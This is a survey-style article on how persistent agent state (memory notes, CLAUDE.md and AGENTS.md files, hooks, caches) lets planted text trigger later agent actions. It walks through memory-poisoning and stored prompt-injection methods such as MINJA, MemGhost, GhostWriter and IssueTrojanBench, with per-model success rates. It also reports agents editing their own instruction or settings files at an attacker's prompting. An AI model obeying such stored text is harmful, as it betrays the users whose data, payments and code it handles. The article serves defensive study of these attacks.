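# Persistent workspace artifacts as delayed triggers for AI agent behavior

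## What agents keep between sessions

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a file editor, a shell or an email client. Many agents now work on one project for weeks over separate sessions, and carry information between them in files, notes, settings and other stored data. These persistent workspace artifacts can change what an agent does long after they were written. Usually this is intended, as when a developer records a coding convention once and the agent follows it from then on. But an agent can follow text planted by an attacker, or a note that is now outdated, in the same way. Research on the attack, under names such as memory poisoning and stored prompt injection, goes back to at least 2024 and grew quickly in 2026.

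### Agents, harnesses and sessions

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, describe an agent as a loop. A program sends the model a task description and checks the reply for tool calls. If a call is sensitive, the program may ask the user for permission. It then runs the calls, appends the results to the text and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when the model's reply marks the task as complete. An agent might take a dozen rounds to fix a failing test, running the test in one round, opening a source file in the next, then editing the file and running the test again.

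The model in this loop only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and stores its state. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka uses "coding agent" and "coding harness" more or less interchangeably, but grants that strictly the agent is the decision loop and the harness is the scaffold around it. The strict usage is worth keeping when discussing stored state, because some artifacts act on the model and others act on the harness.

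The context window is the text that the model can take as input at one time. A session is one run of an agent that starts with a fresh context window. In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, sessions are independent, and a new one starts without the conversation history of the old ones, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. (The word has a second use. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the name "session" to the saved log of everything that happened, which sits outside the context window. Most security papers mean the run.)

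Training sets a model's weights, and working on a task does not change them. If an agent learns on Monday that a test suite needs a local database, the model does not retain that fact for Tuesday. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic's engineers as writing that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". To address this, they had one agent set up the environment and another make progress in each session and leave artifacts for the next.

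Even a single long session can outgrow the context window. Harnesses then often use compaction, which replaces the interaction history with a shorter summary. Anthropic points out that this involves irreversible decisions about what to keep, since it is hard to know which details later steps will need. Any detail the summary omits is lost unless the harness stored it elsewhere.

### The kinds of artifact

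*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a workspace as a persistent digital environment that includes files, terminals, repositories, calendars and databases. Almost anything in it can persist into a later session. The kinds of artifact that matter most for agents differ in who can write them and in what happens to them afterwards.

| Artifact | Example | Who can write it | How it takes effect |
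| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Memory store: notes that an agent or its harness writes and later retrieves | A note that the user wants the package manager pnpm instead of npm | The agent, a separate memory program, the user | The model reads it |
| Instruction file: project guidance that the harness puts into the context window | A CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file with a rule to run the tests before each commit | The user, anyone who can commit to the repository, the agent | The model reads it |
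| Settings and hooks: a hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed event | A hook that runs a style checker after every file edit | The user, anyone who can commit to the repository, plugin authors, administrators | The harness executes it |
| Repository history and existing code | A commit message that explains why a function moved | Anyone who can commit, including agents | The model reads it; the shell executes the code when the agent runs a build or a test |
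| Caches: saved copies that spare the agent or its tools repeated work | The saved output of an earlier test run | The harness, the tools, the agent | The model reads saved text; a build tool may run cached code |

The files an agent keeps between sessions can contain text from the user, the agent and other people. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* attributes CLAUDE.md files to the user and automatic memory notes to Claude. However, Claude can also generate the first CLAUDE.md from the codebase through a built-in command, and users can edit the memory notes by hand. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers share agent setups widely in public repositories, and that a user who pastes one into a workspace adopts every instruction in it.

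These files are common. Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub on October 20, 2025 and found roughly 110,000 matches for CLAUDE.md and 37,500 for AGENTS.md. They also found about 2.7 million commits that listed one of Claude's email addresses as author or co-author. Agents therefore work in repositories where other agents wrote part of the history.

Caches get less attention than instruction files, but *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the main forms of persistent state. The caches it describes hold generated patches, intermediate results, tool outputs and snapshots of files the agent has read, and the agent frequently reads them again in later sessions.

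The last column of the table is important for security. Anthropic describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude tries to follow them, but strict compliance isn't guaranteed. Hooks run as shell commands regardless of what the model decides. The model may therefore disregard a malicious sentence in an instruction file, but its safety training has no effect on whether a malicious command in a hook runs. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists several places where a hook can be stored, including a project settings file that a team can commit to its repository. One person's hook can then reach everyone who works on the project, subject to Claude Code's rule about which workspaces the user trusts.

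Some artifacts that the harness executes also supply text that the model reads. For example, the harness can add a hook's output to the model's context, and Anthropic suggests using this to show the model a project's most recent commits after a compaction. The harness runs a command from a settings file, the command reads the repository history, and the model then reads commit messages that anyone with commit access could have written.

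### Reflected and stored injection

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the user's request, web pages and tool outputs as one sequence of text, so a sentence in a web page that looks like an instruction may work as one. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness as a missing boundary between instructions and data. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the agent's input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides it in content that the agent reads during a legitimate task, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user.

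An outside instruction ordinarily affects an agent only until the session ends. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes how persistent memory can change this. The agent may save the instruction as if it were one of the user's preferences or a standing rule, and still follow it in a later session that no longer contains the text it came from.

Two groups have compared this with cross-site scripting, an old class of attack in which a website delivers an attacker's code to other people's browsers. In the reflected form, the attacker sends a victim a link with a script hidden in the address. The site copies part of the address into the page it returns, as a search page does when it repeats the search term, and the victim's browser runs the script. The site doesn't store the script, so each victim has to open a link containing it. In the stored form, the attacker posts the script as, say, a comment. The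 site saves the comment and serves it to every later reader, even long after the attacker has left, and each reader's browser runs the script with the permissions it grants to the site's own code.

Gadgil and colleagues argue that an ordinary indirect prompt injection resembles the reflected form, while an injection through memory resembles the stored form because the instruction sits in persistent state and can affect any session that loads it. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) base their definition of cross-session stored prompt injection on the same comparison. They treat storage as separate from the delivery path, so both direct and indirect injections can be stored. Memory poisoning, which means causing false or malicious content to enter an agent's memory, is named for what the attacker corrupts. Xie and colleagues treat it as one way to begin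 a stored injection.

The analogy is good but imperfect. A browser runs every script it receives from the site, whereas a model follows a stored instruction only some of the time. A website also returns a comment more or less as the attacker wrote it, while an agent may paraphrase or summarize the text before saving it. Xie and colleagues count an attack as successful even when none of the original wording survives, as long as the text still influences the agent. Searching an agent's stored text for known attack strings is therefore less useful than searching for them on a web server.

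### Writing, retrieving and generating

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the path from one session to a later one in two lines:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the memory store before a session. U is the input during that session, which consists of the user's request, q, and any accompanying documents, web pages or files, d. W is the writing step, which takes U and M and returns new entries, possibly none. The sign ∪ adds these to the old entries to give the updated store, M′. In the second line, U′ is the input of a later session, and R is the retrieval step, which selects entries from the store based on U′. G is the model's generation of a response, y, from U′ and the retrieved entries. For an agent, y may be a tool call.

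Suppose a developer asks for a new web project and adds that the agent should always use pnpm, not npm (request U). Both programs install JavaScript packages, and the preference is an example from Anthropic's documentation. The store M holds one note, about how the developer likes to sign emails. W returns a new entry, "uses pnpm", and M′ contains both notes. A week later the developer asks for a charting library (U′). R returns the note about pnpm but not the one about emails. G receives the request and the note, and its output y is an install command that begins with pnpm, though it might well have begun with npm without the note.

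The second line does not include the document d. If the preference for pnpm had come from a web page that the developer asked the agent to summarize, and W had kept it, the later session would run the same way. Only a record of the entry's source would reveal the difference, and Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism in current systems for keeping one.

An attack works only if W stores the attacker's entry, R returns it in a later session, and G acts on it. Each step's success rate counts only the cases that reached that step. In online-shopping tests by Xie and colleagues, an agent running GLM-5.1 stored the adversarial content in 37.0 percent of attempts. Stored content reached a later session's context in 93.3 percent of cases, and it changed the agent's behavior every time it did. The product of the three rates is 34.5 percent, which agrees up to rounding with the end-to-end rate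 of 34.6 percent that the paper reports. Nearly all the resistance was in the writing step. The end-to-end rate alone would hide this, and the 100 percent rate alone would make the model look defenseless.

The two lines are simplified. W can be a tool call by the model or the work of a separate program that watches the conversation, and Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which it operates. The union sign only adds entries, but an agent's memory system may also summarize entries, replace old ones with new ones, or merge old and new ones, as *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes.

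The model also covers other artifacts with some adjustment. For an instruction file that the harness loads at every start, R returns the whole file whatever U′ contains. Xie and colleagues call this unconditional incorporation, and call it conditional when it depends on a search, an opened file or a tool call. Hooks do not fit the second line because the harness runs them without going through G.

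### Delayed triggers

A delayed trigger is a condition in a later session that makes a stored entry take effect. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes an attack in which a poisoned memory entry has no effect until the user makes a request close to the one the attacker had in mind, such as sending an email or scheduling a meeting. The memory system is then very likely to retrieve the entry, and the agent may add an extra recipient to the message. For a hook, the trigger is an event such as the start of a session. In both cases, the delay lasts until the user does something ordinary. A backdoor also takes effect only on a particular input, but it is behavior that someone has trained into a model's weights, so deleting a file will not remove it.

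The attacker does not have to be present when the trigger occurs, or even know what the later request will be. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that days or weeks can separate the write from the action, so a detector that examines one turn at a time cannot examine both together.

This mechanism does not require an attacker, and it helps to distinguish three kinds of origin. A planted artifact is one that somebody placed, or caused the agent to write, to change the agent's later behavior. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a marketing page that leads an assistant to remember a preference the user never expressed, for one brand of drink. That memory then biases later conversations about shopping.

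An honest artifact can go out of date with no one meaning any harm. The cost can be large, to judge by a test that Zhang and colleagues report in the *Memorix* paper, where an agent wrote code for two programming libraries with documentation for the right version, the wrong version or none:

| Library | Right version | Wrong version | No documentation |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Matplotlib | 65.9% of tasks passed | 52.7% | 58.7% |
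| Torch | 75.6% | 37.8% | 71.1% |

For both libraries, outdated documentation did more damage than having none. The test supplied only wrong-version documents, which is harsher than one stale note among many good ones, and it does not show how often agents encounter stale material in ordinary use. Agents can also misapply memories that are not outdated. *MemSecBench* (2026) has a category for remembered statements that were correct in their original scope but were applied outside it, such as a rule for one client's files being applied to another's. Anthropic's tools partly account for aging. Claude Code can record when Claude last wrote a memory note, and a separate audit checks for instruction files that contradict each other or refer to files that no longer exist.

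An agent's own earlier output is harder to classify. Some agents turn a completed task into a stored procedure, then reuse it and revise it after each run. Dash and colleagues describe how such a loop treats every step that ran without an error as validated and builds the next revision around it. They are concerned about steps inserted by an attacker, but a mistaken step would presumably be kept in the same way, since running without an error is weak evidence that a step was right.

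Retrieval and generation work the same way for all three, but the remedies differ. A filter for hostile instructions won't catch an obsolete build command, and an expiry date does little against an entry that an attacker planted yesterday. The categories also overlap. When an agent summarizes a hostile web page and saves the summary, the file is both a planted artifact and the agent's own earlier output. A log that records only who wrote the file will list the agent.

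## How outside text gets written into an agent's memory

To influence a later session, an attacker first has to get text into the agent's memory. Few attackers can write to the memory store directly, so they rely on the agent or its harness to save the text. Dash and colleagues study an attacker who cannot edit the memory, change the system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness gives the model) or pose as the user, and who does not know which model the agent runs. This attacker can only leave text where the agent will come across it during ordinary work, such as on a web page or in an email.

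### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues identify four channels into long-term memory, which differ in what starts the write and in who decides the content.

The simplest way for text to get into an agent's memory is an explicit instruction. Somebody tells the agent to remember something, and the instruction both triggers the write and determines what is saved. A user's preference for one package manager can get into memory this way. This goes wrong when the instruction comes from a web page and the model treats it as the user's own. In a delayed version, a document contains an instruction to save some statement once the user says yes. The agent summarizes the document and asks the user a question, and when the user says yes to that question, the agent saves the statement.

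Many system prompts contain a standing policy on memory, such as to save relevant or important information. Anything the agent reads can then be saved if the model judges that it meets the policy. Dash and colleagues found this kind of wording in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that works with its user's email, files and calendar. Such a policy covers relevance but not source, so a false statement can satisfy it as easily as a true one. The model can't reliably correct for this because it may fail to distinguish text from different sources once they share a context window.

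The third channel is compaction, which summarizes a long session so that it can continue. Some agents also save the summary to long-term memory. The harness starts the write when the context window fills up or the session ends, and the content depends on the compaction prompt and how the model summarizes. These prompts typically don't require the model to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Models also treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a false claim is more likely to survive if it appears in several places. Attackers have some influence over the timing too, because a long document fills the window and can trigger compaction while the document is still in it.

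The last channel turns experience into a reusable skill, a stored procedure that the agent loads when a similar task comes up. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, works this way. A new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or a successful finish can trigger the process. The agent then judges whether the run is worth reusing and writes the skill, which is stored without any inspection. If a document led the agent to fetch a configuration file from an attacker's server during the run, that fetch can become a step in the skill. Dash and colleagues consider skills a more serious target than stored facts because a skill lays out actions, while a false fact only informs later reasoning.

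The same document can enter memory through more than one channel. If a user asks the agent to save a procedure as a skill, for example, the write counts as an explicit instruction because the user's request started it. This matters for defense because a harness that asked the user to confirm every explicit command to remember something would not affect the other three channels.

### Write rates on two agents

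To measure how often such writes succeed, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless cases for counting false alarms. Each attack case consists of a user's request, outside content containing the attacker's text, the memory entry the attacker wants, and a later question on a related subject. The agent carries out the request, and a judge model then checks the memory store for that entry, accepting paraphrases. In a new session, the agent receives the later question, and the judge checks whether the response reflects the planted entry. The researchers tested OpenClaw and HERMES with default prompts and memory settings, both running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

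In MPBench, the "attack success rate" is a write rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's content ended up in storage. Gadgil and colleagues use the same phrase for cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. MPBench's "retrieval success rate" is closer to a usage rate, the share of successful writes that affected the later response.

| Attack | Signal | OpenClaw: write rate | OpenClaw: used, if written | HERMES: write rate | HERMES: used, if written |
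| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Command to save something | Strong | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command that takes effect when the user says yes | Strong | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim repeated so that compaction keeps it | Strong | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| False fact that fits the saving policy | Weak | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False record of a past success | Weak | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
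| Harmful step that becomes part of a skill | Weak | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

HERMES stored the attacker's content about twice as often as OpenClaw. The HERMES average includes the attack on skills, which OpenClaw does not create in this way, but excluding that attack would raise the average to 68.3 percent and widen the gap slightly. Both agents ran the same model, so the cause must lie in how the two harnesses handle memory. Dash and colleagues point to HERMES's much more permissive policy on what to save and to its compaction of memory at 2,200 characters, a threshold that an attacker's text easily reaches.

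The saving policy probably explains the largest difference in the table. False facts that fit the policy got into storage in 8.33 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 64.50 percent on HERMES, and this attack does not depend on compaction. The rate for the attack that does depend on compaction was 45.10 percent on OpenClaw and 85.17 percent on HERMES, as one would expect from a low compaction threshold. But the study compared the agents as shipped, without varying one setting at a time, so it can't show how much each setting contributes.

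The attack worked from start to finish in about 5 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 43 percent on HERMES, calculated by multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the products. The gap between the two agents grows from twofold for writing to memory to eightfold overall because HERMES puts its saved memory into every new session, while OpenClaw has to search for it.

### Strong and weak signals

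The signal column records whether the attacker's text contains a pattern that a program could detect in the raw input. A web page that tells the agent to remember that the user prefers to skip a login check has a strong signal, because a program can look for the command to remember. A weak-signal attack contains no command. For example, a network guide might state that staff normally re-enter their password at a certain address, which belongs to the attacker, and the agent saves this as a fact about the network. Somebody who didn't know the right address could not tell the false guide from a real one. Input filters in the same study caught fewer weak-signal attacks than strong-signal ones.

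On OpenClaw, strong-signal attacks had an average write rate of 44 percent, against 20 percent for weak-signal attacks. The permissive policy on HERMES nearly removed the difference, with averages of 68 and 65 percent. The plain command to save something had the lowest write rate on HERMES and the second lowest on OpenClaw, perhaps because the model has learned to distrust blunt commands in outside text. Since the most recognizable attack was among the least effective, a defense that looked good against it might do little against the others.

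These numbers come from a single model, and another model, Llama 3.1, generated the attack texts from templates. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark supplied the attacker's text beside the request and labeled it as untrusted external data. An agent that fetches its own email may get no such warning, so its write rates could be higher.

### Writing through past tasks

Before MPBench, other researchers had studied agents whose memory consists of past tasks. These agents save a record of each finished task, with the user's query and the reasoning that followed, and retrieve the most similar records as examples when a new query arrives. Early attacks assumed that the attacker could edit the records directly. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary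 user who only sends queries and reads the answers.

Suppose a hospital's agent looks up prescriptions, and an attacker wants requests about patient A to return patient B's prescription. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false remark that the data is now under patient B. The agent repeats the remark in its reasoning, looks up patient B, and saves the whole exchange as a record. In further queries, the attacker shortens the remark step by step until it is gone. The agent now has its earlier records as examples, so it keeps making the substitution. The final record contains an innocent question followed by wrong reasoning. Because the question closely resembles what a real user would ask about patient A, the agent is likely to retrieve the record when someone does.

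Dong and colleagues tested this on three agents, for online shopping, medical records and general questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2 percent of attempts to store a malicious record succeeded, and 76.8 percent of attacks produced the intended wrong reasoning. Both models are now old, but the bigger limitation is that the attack requires a memory shared between users, so that the attacker's records can reach the victim. The agents also decide which records to keep partly from user feedback, and the attacker gives the feedback on the malicious ones. To attack a personal agent with one user, the attacker would first have to get into that person's account. Dong and colleagues mention account hijacking as an option, but an attacker who had hijacked the account could probably do harm more directly.

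*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) plants false records in memory through a document instead of queries. The attacker puts made-up examples of successful past tasks, along with executable code, into a file such as a README, which introduces a software project. An agent that reads the file stores the examples in memory. When it later faces a similar task, it retrieves them as though they were its own experience and imitates the procedure. The attack needs no special trigger phrase, and its effect lasts until someone purges the memory. MPBench tests the same kind of false success records, which were stored in 31.67 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 73.33 percent on HERMES. On HERMES, these records were the least likely of the planted entries to affect a later response, so storing a false success does not necessarily lead an agent to imitate it.

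All these routes require the agent to read the text and write or approve an entry, but text can also get into memory without the agent's involvement. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes ten test tasks in which a skill (an add-on the user installs, possibly from a stranger) or earlier tampering on the disk adds a section directly to the agent's memory file. The file is plain text with no integrity check, so any program with permission to edit it can add text, even if the model refuses every suspicious request to remember something.

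### One email

Personal agents read their users' email, and anyone who knows a user's address can send a message. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, study how far an attacker can get with a single message. They count an attack as successful only if the agent saves a false memory, does not reveal this to the user in its visible reply, and behaves differently in a later session because of that memory. (The "claws" are OpenClaw and similar agents.)

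The condition on the reply matters because agents tend to report what they have done, and a user who reads that the agent has saved an odd preference can tell it to undo the change. But many personal agents also run in the background, where a scheduler has them check the inbox periodically and message the user only if something is urgent. A memory write during such a run may produce no visible message. The study assumes that users don't routinely inspect stored memory or tool logs, which seems realistic for most people.

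The attacker in this study cannot test emails on the victim's agent, so the attack method, MemGhost, trains a language model using a local imitation agent. The model writes emails, the imitation agent processes them, and a judge scores whether the agent stored the false memory in a usable form and whether its reply revealed it. A memory gets full credit if it is stored in a file that the agent loads every session, but only a fifth if the agent would have to find it through a later search. After training, the model writes an email for a new false memory in one attempt.

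On 56 test cases not used in training, 87.5 percent of attacks met all three conditions against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 71.4 percent did so against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. These rates partly reflect how Zhang, Zhao and colleagues chose the cases. They started with 200 candidates, inserted each false memory directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that produced the harmful behavior. The 87.5 percent rate therefore applies to false memories already known to work once stored. If all 92 rejected candidates would have failed, the rate over the original 200 would be about 47 percent. Selecting cases that worked on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 may also explain part of the gap between its rate and the Claude agent's.

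Even 47 percent is far above the roughly 5 percent that MPBench's results imply for OpenClaw. The studies used different models, and MPBench did not select its cases for memories that work. The difference in attack texts probably matters more, since MPBench's came from templates, while MemGhost optimized each email for the whole path. OpenClaw's low rates in MPBench are therefore weak evidence that it would withstand a prepared attacker.

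Optimizing for the whole path matters because its steps can work against each other. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four earlier attacks on four memory systems, using 100 cases from a standard memory benchmark. The attacks add wording that makes a planted text easier to find later, but with that wording the systems saved the text less often, on average 47.3 percent of the time instead of 59.4 percent. The systems then rewrote much of what they saved. Later searches found the text 93.1 percent of the time when the researchers put the original straight into storage, but only 77.9 percent of the time after the usual rewriting.

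Summarizing before saving therefore gives some accidental protection. Experiments that plant text directly in a searchable memory skip this step, so they tend to overstate how often a real attack's text is retrieved. The protection is limited, however, because an attacker can write text that is designed to survive it. Zang and colleagues built an attack that tunes one text to be written to memory, retrieved and used, and its end-to-end success rate was 19.1 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method.

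### Rewriting instruction files

The best place for an attacker's text is a file that the harness loads every time it starts. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all three, text that the agent wrote to a project or user memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session, and a note in the user-level file reappeared in every project. Two studies from July 2026 seem to disagree about whether outside text can make an agent edit such a file.

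Gadgil and colleagues write that untrusted outside content rarely causes an agent to overwrite its own trusted files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) had coding agents work on malicious GitHub issues. An issue is a bug report or feature request, and anyone can usually post one on a public project. Of all the attacks, 66.5 percent got past every safeguard of the agent and its model. One of the four attack types directs the agent to weaken the files that govern its own behavior, and *IssueTrojanBench: 79% Attack Success Rate*, a commentary on the study, reports that this type succeeded 84.7 percent of the time.

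The two findings rest on very different amounts of evidence. The main experiments of Gadgil and colleagues began with malicious text already in the files and did not address how it got there. Their statement about overwriting comes from earlier exploration, which a footnote describes as attempts that "do not trivially succeed". They don't report the number of attempts or the success rate. The failures are still informative, because the test workspace included instructions for agents to update their own instruction files freely and without asking, which should have made the attack easier. But an unknown number of informal attempts can't establish that such writes are rare.

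IssueTrojanBench covers fewer distinct cases than its 4,176 runs suggest. According to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, the 66.5 percent figure represents 2,776 unsafe actions in those runs, which all come from six original issues in two Python projects and use one wording of the developer's request. The commentary also reports an identical success rate of 72.2 percent for five of the six ways of delivering the attack, including PDFs, websites and issue comments, so the variants behaved much like repetitions of the same few tests. The benchmark counts the unsafe action itself, so the 84.7 percent figure is in effect a write rate and does not show what a later session would do with the changed file.

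Accounts differ on which files the agents changed. The same commentary names CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and .cursorrules, the rules file of the code editor Cursor. *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests* (2026) lists Codex's settings file, .codex/config.toml, instead of AGENTS.md. Both include CLAUDE.md, so there is evidence that agents edit instruction files whether or not AGENTS.md was one of them.

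The results most likely differ because the outside text played a different role in each study. In IssueTrojanBench, the developer gives the agent the issue as its task, so a request in the issue to edit a rules file looks like part of the job. Gadgil and colleagues studied outside content that the user had not adopted as instructions, which an agent has more reason to distrust. The models may also explain part of the difference, since the studies had none in common. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026) reports a success rate across all four attack types of 84.8 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex Desktop and 41.1 percent for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Singh and colleagues attribute almost all rejections to the models rather than the harnesses.

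Other cases also suggest that agents are not generally reluctant to edit these files. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a prompt injection that made Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, change its own settings file, which led to unauthorized code running on the developer's machine. In experiments by Gadgil and colleagues, GPT-5.2 read an ordinary notes file containing a planted instruction to install a vulnerable package. It did not install the package, but it copied the requirement into AGENTS.md, where every later session would load it. In other runs, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 recognized an attack in AGENTS.md, deleted it, and added a security rule of their own. Agents evidently edit their instruction files when they think the edit is legitimate, so an attacker mainly needs to make it look legitimate.

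Hidden attacks through issues are rare. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents and found 47 attacks. Four were in README files, and 43 were in issues, pull requests and comments, or about one in 3.3 million such items. The count leaves out visible malicious requests, which an agent may follow just as readily. Some of the attacks were petty, such as a bait issue that one account posted in eleven of its own repositories to make visiting agents star its projects and follow it. The attackers mostly targeted agents that project maintainers run themselves, and at least one had evidently read a project's workflow files before writing the issue.

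## How a stored memory is retrieved and changes later actions

After an attacker's text is stored, a later session has to load it before the model can act on it. Some memory systems load everything they hold into every session. Others search their contents, so the user's request determines whether the attacker's text is loaded.

### Three ways to load memories

Pulipaka and colleagues compare three methods of retrieval. In similarity search, an embedding model turns each memory into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts about similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When a request arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and compares it with every memory:

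sim(q, m) = e(q) · e(m) / (|e(q)| |e(m)|)

Here q is the request, m is a memory, and e(q) and e(m) are their vectors. This measure, the cosine similarity, is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The system returns the k memories with the highest scores. Mem0, an open-source memory system, works this way. The version in the study has no minimum score, so a search with k = 5 returns five memories even if none is closely related to the request.

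Another method gives the request and the whole memory store to a separate language model to select useful memories. This model can reject a memory that only shares words with the request, and it can return nothing. This method requires an extra model call for each request.

The simplest retrieval method loads every memory every time. Pulipaka and colleagues say that ChatGPT and OpenClaw do this. Useful and poisoned memories are then always retrieved, and their effect depends only on how the model treats them.

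### The user's question as the trigger

Suppose an agent has stored a false note that a supplier now wants payment into a different bank account. The note scores low if the user asks for a flight to Lisbon, so the system doesn't load it. When the user asks the agent to pay the supplier, the note scores high and the system loads it, just when it can do harm. The attacker only has to guess roughly what the user will ask about, and most of that guess follows from the lie, since a false bank account matters only when a payment comes up.

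An attacker can also tune the wording. Pulipaka and colleagues rewrite planted memories to raise their average similarity to n likely requests:

(1/n) Σ sim(qᵢ, m)

One language model proposes rewrites, another rejects any that change the meaning, and the search keeps the best of those that remain. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes a similar attack, GhostWriter, which takes likely topics from a public collection of business emails. In its tests, the attacker and the victims used different embedding models, so the tuning doesn't seem to require knowing which model the victim uses.

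The same study shows that storing a malicious message has little effect unless the agent later retrieves it. The study also tested standard prompt injections from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. Agents stored these about as often as GhostWriter's messages, but acted on them in later sessions at most 16.7 percent of the time, compared with an average of about 60 percent for GhostWriter. The paper attributes this to low retrieval rates, since the AgentDojo injections were not written to match a later request.

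### Results for six models

Pulipaka and colleagues (May 2026) ran the largest test of the whole path on current commercial models. They built 700 pairs, each combining a document with an attacker's goal. The documents came from 15 sources, such as news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs, the goal was to change what the assistant says, for example by making it favor a brand. In the other 200, the goal was to change what an agent does with its tools, such as where it uploads files. An automated search produced a reusable attack template, and a judge model checked whether the saved memory had the meaning the attacker wanted.

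The follow-up test used 400 of the goals in new sessions without the document. Only half the requests were on a subject related to the planted memory. The agent-action sessions ran in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw.

| Model | Write rate, behavior | Write rate, agent action | Usage rate, behavior | Usage rate, agent action | End to end, behavior | End to end, agent action |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
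| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% | 52.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% | 69.0% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% | not given | not given |

The write rates are shares of all document and goal pairs, measured with the model managing its own memory through a tool. The usage rates are shares of later sessions in which the request is related and the planted memory is already in the context window. The end-to-end rates are shares of all attempts, also with related requests, but with a separate model selecting the memories.

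Sonnet 4.6 was unusual in refusing to save instructions about agent actions. When it did not save them, it had usually told the user that it would not follow the request in the document, whereas the other models mostly ignored the attack. But Sonnet's resistance was largely limited to the saving step and to agent-action instructions. It saved nearly two thirds of the behavior memories, and once an agent-action memory was in its context window, Sonnet acted on it in 60 percent of related sessions. A team that used one model to write memories and another to read them could therefore lose most of the protection.

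Write rates also depended on the attack text and the harness. An older attack, which places the attacker's statement in a fake user review, succeeded on GPT-5.4 in only 3.0 percent of behavior cases, compared with 99.4 percent for the optimized template. GPT-5.5 stored almost everything under a setup modeled on OpenAI's own, but less with the document format and memory tools of Claude or Gemini. When a separate model, the memory manager, saved the memories, GPT-5.5's write rates fell to 75.0 percent for behavior and 46.5 percent for agent actions. In that setup, the assistant must repeat the planted content in its answer and the memory manager must choose to keep it.

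When some attacks were repeated by hand on the public web versions of the assistants, ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. These attacks had already worked in the main tests, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products but doesn't show how common it is.

### Related and unrelated requests

Retrieval rates depended heavily on the method. Each rate below is the share of stored memories that reached a later session, and each range covers the six models.

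| Retrieval method | Behavior, related request | Behavior, unrelated request | Agent action, related request | Agent action, unrelated request |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Separate selecting model | 90–95% | 3–8% | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Similarity search, k = 5 | 90–92% | 3–6% | 100% | 98–99% |
| Similarity search, k = 15 | 97–99% | 34–44% | 100% | 99% |

A narrow similarity search was about as selective as a separate model for behavior memories, but it was hardly selective at all for agent actions. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that requests to an agent and planted instructions about agent work resemble each other even when their subjects differ. A request to clean up a server and a planted rule about exporting files both use words about commands and files, so the rule can outrank dozens of memories about the user's tastes. The low figure of 13 to 18 percent therefore depends on the model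 that selects the memories, and it should not be expected for an agent that relies on similarity search. The similarity search in these tests chose from a small store of 40 to 60 memories.

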